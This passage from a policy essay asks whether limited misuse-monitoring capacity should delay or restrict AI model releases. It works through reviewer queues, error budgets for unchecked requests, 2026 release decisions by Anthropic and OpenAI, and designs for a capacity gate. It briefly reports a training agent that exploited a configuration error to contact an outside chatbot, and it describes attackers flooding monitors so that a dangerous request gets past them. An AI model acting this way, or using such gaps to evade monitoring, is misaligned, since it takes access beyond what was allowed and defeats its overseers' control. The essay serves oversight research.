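The company should base these decisions on both utilisation and the age of the oldest open case. Utilisation gives the earlier warning, but it depends on an estimate of capacity that may be wrong. If cases started taking 15 minutes each, the team could complete only 268 an hour. A dashboard still set to a capacity of 402 would show 90% utilisation while the queue grew by 94 cases an hour. The rising age of the oldest case would show that the capacity estimate was wrong.

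AWS's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* explains that Amazon measures the age of queued messages for this reason. Its service for connected devices measures first delivery attempts separately, because some devices are offline or slow to read their messages. A misuse team could measure the time to first review separately too, so that cases waiting for a customer's reply don't look like a shortage of reviewers.

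Restrictions need to take effect quickly because backlogs build up much faster than they clear. In AWS's example, staff take 30 minutes to respond to a surge in a customer's traffic. If the queue receives ten times as much work as the system can process in that time, clearing it takes 300 minutes. Many Amazon systems reject incoming work more aggressively as a backlog grows. In the review example, cutting admissions from 121 million to about 60 million requests a day would free enough time to clear a backlog of 2,000 cases in about nine hours.

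The company should expand access slowly because the effects take time to appear. If the offline monitor can take 24 hours to flag a request and reviewers can take another 24 to open the case, the company should wait at least 48 hours between increases. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* warns against mistaking first-day load for steady-state load, so the company shouldn't base permanent limits on launch-day figures.

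Using one threshold for both expanding and restricting access would make access oscillate. If the threshold were 90% of monitoring capacity, a company at 89% might admit 10% more traffic, reach 98%, cut traffic by 10%, return to 88% and start again. Engineers have a similar problem when software adds and removes servers automatically. Kubernetes' *KEP-853* proposes separate speeds for adding and removing, and a waiting period to prevent rapid switching.

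For example, the company could expand access by 20% whenever utilisation had stayed below 70% for 48 hours and every case had met its deadline. It could restrict access as soon as utilisation exceeded 90% or a case had waited 18 of its permitted 24 hours. If it started at 60 million requests a day, three expansions over six days would take it to 72, 86 and then 104 million. Utilisation would then be 77%, so access would stay at 104 million. This is 17 million requests a day below the maximum, but it leaves room for existing users to make more requests.

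The company should also decide how much access it can guarantee to existing users. If 12 of the 67 reviewers were absent, the remaining 55 could support 99 million requests a day at 90% utilisation. The company could guarantee existing users that amount and offer anything above it to new users, on the condition that it can withdraw this extra access later. If monitoring came under strain, the company would first close sign-ups and postpone batch jobs, then withdraw the extra access, and limit existing users only if those steps weren't enough.

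### A budget for unchecked requests

An error budget is the number of failures a service can have before reliability engineers must stop changing it. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service with a target of 99.9%. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail on 1,000 of them. After more failures than that, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

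A company could apply the same method to monitoring coverage. A 99.9% target over a billion requests permits one million unchecked requests. At 200 million requests a day, that budget has to last five days. If monitoring failed completely and every request still went through, the budget would run out in about seven minutes.

Pausing releases would help less with monitoring than it does with ordinary software, where Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. If traffic is overloading the monitors, pausing model updates won't restore coverage. The company also has to admit fewer requests, while continuing to release repairs to the monitors.

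Google Cloud (2018) recommends measuring the budget over a rolling period, so that the response to an outage depends less on its date. If the budget reset each month, a company could miss a million requests on the 30th and resume expansion two days later. Google Cloud also warns that changes pile up during a long freeze and often cause failures when releases resume. A waitlist can create a similar problem, because admitting everyone on it at once would cause a second launch surge.

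Thurgood's policy lets a team keep working on new features if users outside the target's scope, such as load testers or penetration testers, consumed the budget. Misuse monitoring needs a stricter rule for hostile traffic because an attacker might flood the monitors to get a dangerous request past them. The company should count every resulting miss against the budget.

A simple count also treats all misses alike. Suppose one million of the billion requests come from agents with network-scanning tools. The monitors could miss all of these, check everything else and still meet the 99.9% target. A failed request in a game mostly inconveniences the player, but an unchecked agent could attack someone who has never used the model.

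High-risk traffic therefore needs its own budget. A 99.999% target for those million agent requests would permit ten misses. If monitoring missed more than that, the company could switch off the scanning tool without restricting ordinary chats. Where a single answer could do serious harm, the budget should be zero.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its most capable models in stages in 2026, but it cited dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards as reasons, not monitoring load. On 7 April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the restriction largely to the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling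 Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, did not require the restriction.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and says more than 40 other organisations received access. Probes monitored their use for activities ranging from developing computer worms to looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not block requests that the probes flagged, because it wanted trusted defenders to be able to use the model fully. It therefore relied on vetting users to prevent much of the misuse that real-time blocking would prevent in a public release.

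Anthropic needed better safeguards before it could offer similar capabilities to everyone. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said it would first launch new safeguards with a Claude Opus model that posed less risk. This is a form of staged release in which the company tests the safeguards on a weaker model.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". An external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

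Anthropic tied part of the rollout to capacity. Customers who paid by usage got full access on the first day, but subscription plans included the model only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore the model to their plans. The company said demand would be high and hard to predict, which suggests it meant the capacity to run the model. It did not mention a shortage of monitoring or reviewers, so neither release is evidence of a company limiting access to match its monitoring capacity.

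The launch does show why cautious classifiers need an automatic response. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, and that Claude Opus 4.8 answered in those sessions instead. Switching models automatically requires no human reviewers. If a model had 10 million sessions a day and 5% triggered its safeguards, reviewing each flagged session by hand for ten minutes would require almost 3,500 reviewers on duty around the clock.

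OpenAI also began its release of GPT-5.6 in June with a limited preview for trusted partners. It did so at the US government's request, and here too the stated reason was not monitoring load. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

### Customers who depend on the model

Sudden restrictions can also be very disruptive, as happened in Fable 5's first weeks. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government was concerned about a jailbreak. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

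Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had to switch models without notice. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told developers using the model through its service that Vercel did not know if or when access would return. Those developers could still use Anthropic's other models.

Access returned on 1 July, again in stages. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company restored its own services first and the major cloud platforms later. Until 7 July, subscribers on several plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance. The restored model had a new classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. A company that restores a model after changing its safeguards should measure the escalation rate again, because the old admission limit may no longer be correct.

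The suspension had nothing to do with monitoring capacity, but a company with overloaded monitors would have the same difficulty if it couldn't tell which customers to restrict. It needs to record in advance which accounts it has vetted, which tools each account uses, and which accounts belong to providers of essential services. Otherwise, it may have to restrict a hospital and an anonymous new account in the same way.

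Earlier withdrawals affected fewer businesses. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because its output included made-up information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more customers rely on them, especially if those customers might move to a competitor.

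To make restrictions easier to use, they recommend that developers write them into customer contracts and arrange alternatives for customers before an emergency. In their scenario about higher prompt limits, the company restores the old limit but exempts pre-approved customers such as emergency services and energy suppliers. In another, attackers have found ways around the safeguards, and the company withdraws the model even from approved customers because the attackers could break into their accounts. The company therefore still has to monitor exempt customers, and it has to reserve enough capacity for their traffic before it admits anyone else.

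## Should inadequate monitoring capacity stop a release?

A company that fails a capacity test can delay the release, limit access, or release the model anyway and accept that some misuse will go unchecked. The rules that apply in late 2026 mostly leave that choice to the company.

### What current rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of two frameworks the company applies to its releases, covers the most severe harms, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before release, a model that reaches the "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development too. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections,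 but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

This version dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, the company still used it to judge Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the EU. It sets a lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced the risk enough. After a launch, it uses classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations to help decide whether it needs more measures.

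OpenAI also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning may fail. If the reasoning relies on monitoring, overload is one of those conditions, so a capacity test would fit into a document that OpenAI already has to write. Capacity could matter most for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, because OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing the model beforehand.

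OpenAI said in November 2026 that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees start using the model outside the research environment, and again before its public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra. After release, OpenAI relies partly on AI agents and people to investigate users who may be misusing the model, according to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI could therefore use the review before public release to check whether those investigators can handle the workload at launch.

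Anthropic has loosened its rules on pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not provide adequate protections. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once it had implemented the required safeguards and reassessed the model. In February 2026 the company "dialed back" its language on pausing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

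Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with procedures for publication and external review. An April update authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic). A reviewer could ask for the results of a capacity test, but a critical review would not automatically stop a release.

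The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability level. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to give the people managing those risks appropriate staff and computing resources, which comes close to a duty to have enough monitoring capacity. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review the adequacy of their protections when deciding whether to deploy a model.

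None of these release conditions specifies a peak load that monitoring must handle. A company can be required to monitor, or to show that its safeguards are adequate, without specifically having to prove how many requests its monitors can check. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the broader criticism that the 2025 framework's sections on safeguards generally give no required level of assurance. A capacity requirement would supply one measurable part of the missing standard.

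The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, could lead to a requirement that companies have adequate monitoring capacity before a release. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include a capacity test, which the auditors could check.

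### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The nearest precedent for a capacity gate is a pause in training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring to more training runs. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

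OpenAI resumed its research workloads one by one as they met the new requirements, giving priority to safety research. A company that makes releases depend on monitoring capacity could restore features the same way, as monitoring for each became adequate. But OpenAI's stated requirement was that its monitoring, alignment and security meet higher standards. It gave no figure for how much traffic the monitors had to handle, and it was preparing for risky behaviour by its own models, not a surge of customers.

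The new monitoring system includes a time limit that would suit misuse monitoring. When it raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A similar rule for customers would suspend an account if its case wasn't reviewed by the deadline. Overload would then interrupt some innocent users' work but would not give attackers more time.

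OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. A capacity test that ended when a reviewer opened the case would not have measured most of that delay.

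OpenAI's Control Room system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier research models stop producing output. This fail-closed rule shows that OpenAI is willing to lose research time when it loses control over a model. Applying the same rule to a public product would be far more disruptive, because a short fault could interrupt service for millions of customers.

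OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes employees' use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as something to work towards. A capacity gate would apply the same principle to release by requiring evidence, before the load arrives, that monitoring can handle it.

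### The case for a gate

A safety case that holds under ordinary traffic can fail on launch day. Suppose it relies on a classifier checking every request before the user gets an answer, but a load test shows that the classifier will check only two-thirds of requests at the forecast peak. The company then knows before the release that this assumption will be wrong, so the safety case no longer justifies releasing the model.

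The best reason for a gate is that it doesn't require a stricter safety standard. The company has already decided how much monitoring the model needs, and the gate only requires that much to be in place when users arrive.

Some harms are also impossible to undo. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if its severe harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. Banning a user cannot take back dangerous answers the model has already given, whereas a bank can sometimes return money lost to fraud.

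A rough calculation shows how much the decision depends on the size of the harm. Delay is worthwhile if:

p × H > c × d

Here p is the extra chance of serious harm from releasing the model with overloaded monitors, and H is the damage that harm would do. Each day of delay causes a total loss of c, including what users lose, and d is the number of days.

Suppose a week's delay costs $20 million a day, or $140 million in total. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the lower limit in OpenAI's governance framework, delay is worthwhile only if overload raises the chance of that harm by more than 14 percentage points. If the harm would cost $200 billion, which is within the range of the Preparedness Framework, an increase of 0.07 percentage points, or about one in 1,400, is enough. Nobody can measure the increase that precisely, but a company may be able to judge whether one of that size is plausible.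 The same shortage of capacity could therefore justify delaying a model that can help with biological weapons but not one that can only help with small frauds.

Another argument for a gate is that companies make worse decisions under launch pressure. On launch day, staff can see every user the system refuses but not the misuse that goes unchecked, so letting requests through without monitoring "just until the traffic drops" will look like the better choice. If the company has set a limit in advance, someone has to make a deliberate exception to exceed it.

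Competition adds to this pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and Anthropic later softened its commitment to pause. These changes show that companies sometimes loosen commitments that could delay a release, though neither shows that a company has let requests go unchecked to protect a launch. A gate that the company can rewrite is therefore weaker than one that an outside body also checks. U.S. Bank, for example, kept its alert caps for years even though its own tests had shown what it was missing, and it later paid a large penalty.

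### Objections and replies

Real-time blocking may make the other stages less important. If a classifier stops every harmful request, a three-day review backlog matters much less. Refusals trained into the model are even less sensitive to load because they don't depend on a separate monitor. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

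That still left 8.5% for the other safeguards to catch, and OpenAI relies on classifiers and offline detection as well as refusals. The objection is a good reason to narrow the gate so that it tests only the monitoring stages the safety case relies on.

Limiting access is often better than delaying the whole release. For example, when OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first. A company can use the earlier admission formula to calculate how many requests its monitors can support, and delay access for the remaining users. In the cost example, serving 60% of demand during the week would reduce the cost of waiting from $140 million to $56 million, if that cost is proportional to unserved demand.

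Limiting the number of users would solve most capacity shortages, because fewer requests mean less monitoring work. It wouldn't help if monitoring fails even at low traffic. For example, a classifier might time out on every long agent transcript, or the company might have nobody qualified to judge a certain kind of biology case. A random limit also does little against a single dangerous person who gets in early, unless the monitors can check that person's requests properly. In those cases, the company has to withhold the capability or vet its users.

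Forecasts are unreliable, so a gate could delay a model for a surge that never comes or approve one that then receives three times the expected traffic. The company can avoid much of this problem by capping traffic at the load its monitoring handled in testing. If its classifiers passed at 15,000 requests a second, the gateway should admit no more than that. When demand is higher, some users will have to wait, but every request will still be checked. The company will still have to adjust the limit for human review after release, once it knows the real escalation rate.

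Passing the test might also make managers too confident. They could treat the model as safe when the test showed only that monitoring could handle a certain amount of familiar misuse. Clear wording can reduce this risk of having a gate but not remove it. The acceptance record should also list the changes that would invalidate the result, such as a new tool or longer agent tasks. The company should treat an inconclusive test as a failure. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to capabilities, treating models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

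Delaying a release hurts people who would use the model well. Security teams would wait longer for help finding flaws in their own systems, and researchers would lose time. More monitoring also uses chips that could serve customers. OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". Smaller companies may find a gate harder to pass, since a small pool of monitors needs proportionally more spare capacity.

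Some users might respond to a delay by moving to a rival with weaker monitoring, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's supervision. How much this matters depends on who moves, since harmless users who switch do not add to the risk of misuse. An attacker who can get equally good help from an open-weight model has little reason to use a monitored service in the first place. The delay therefore achieves least when another model offers similar dangerous help with weaker safeguards.

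The company should account for this by using a lower value for p. But the company needs evidence about a specific alternative model, since otherwise every company could use its competitors as an excuse to release. A capacity gate also can't control models that people run themselves. The forum version of Redwood Research's essay, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, acknowledges the same limit on its proposals, which assume that a company controls access to the model.

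Finally, more monitoring can reduce privacy. A company that hires reviewers to pass the test gives more people access to private conversations. OpenAI has also let its monitors examine more context for high-risk users, and its investigators can combine information from several accounts.

A company can pass the gate without any of this by admitting fewer requests, improving its classifiers or buying more chips to run the same checks. Faster monitoring might even protect privacy, since a company that checks each exchange within a day has less reason to store it for weeks.

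### Four ways to design the rule

If monitoring fails the test, a company could stop the whole release, withhold only the riskiest capabilities, limit access automatically, or only publish the result. The table applies each option to the earlier example, in which demand is 200 million requests a day but the 67 reviewers can support only 121 million.

| Design | What happens after the failed test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
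|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | Nobody gets the model until monitoring can support all 200 million requests | It leaves the least room for interpretation | It also blocks the 121 million requests that monitoring could support |
| Gate for high-risk capabilities | The company withholds the network-scanning tool and serves the remaining 190 million requests | It causes delay only where a missed request could do serious harm | The company may misjudge which capabilities are dangerous |
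| Automatic access limit | The company serves 121 million requests and the other users wait | It can adjust as the company learns the real load | It fails if the estimate of capacity is wrong |
| Disclosure without a gate | The company serves all 200 million requests and publishes the shortfall | It costs users the least | About 4,750 cases a day join the backlog |

A hard gate is the easiest design for an outsider to check, but it also gives the company the strongest reason to make the test easy. A narrow failure would block the whole launch, so managers might lower the forecast of peak load or borrow chips for the day of the test. With an automatic limit on traffic, the company would have less reason to hide a narrow failure, because the limit would turn away only a small share of the traffic.

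A gate for high-risk capabilities would fit into rules that companies already have. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models into High and Critical levels, and the company could add a test of monitoring capacity to the safeguards it requires at each. But a tool may look harmless until users combine it with another. The company would need to repeat the classification whenever it added tools or let agents work for longer.

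An automatic limit works only if software can enforce it without waiting for a manager's approval, and if the company keeps its capacity estimate up to date.

Disclosure would help customers and regulators compare companies, and it could embarrass a company into hiring more reviewers. But a company could publish a large backlog and change nothing, so disclosure works better alongside the other designs.

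Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested a related rule in an online discussion. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with a company's models, the company would have to either shut down its API endpoint, through which customers' software reaches the model, or pay for enough extra human review to make a failure five times less likely. In the earlier calculation, monitoring had a 5% chance of catching each of an attacker's 100 queries. Raising that chance to 6.5% would achieve the fivefold reduction if the chances were independent.

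Greenblatt's rule is based on misuse that has already happened, while a capacity gate depends on the load a company expects. Real cases are better evidence than a forecast, and the rule lets the company choose between closing the service and paying for more protection. However, overloaded monitors find fewer cases, so the number of investigations could stay below the limit because monitoring was failing. The rule therefore needs a capacity test alongside it.

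For most releases, the automatic limit is the best default, because it deals with overload while serving as many people as monitoring can support. A company should add a hard gate for capabilities that could cause severe and irreversible harm, and withhold those capabilities until monitoring meets its requirements at the load the company plans to admit. Vetted users could get access earlier if the company can monitor them closely enough.

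Someone will still be able to make exceptions to a capacity gate. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, which decides, so a gate under the current framework would not bind the people most responsible for the launch. The company could require its leaders to send each exception in writing to the board's safety committee and an outside auditor before the release.
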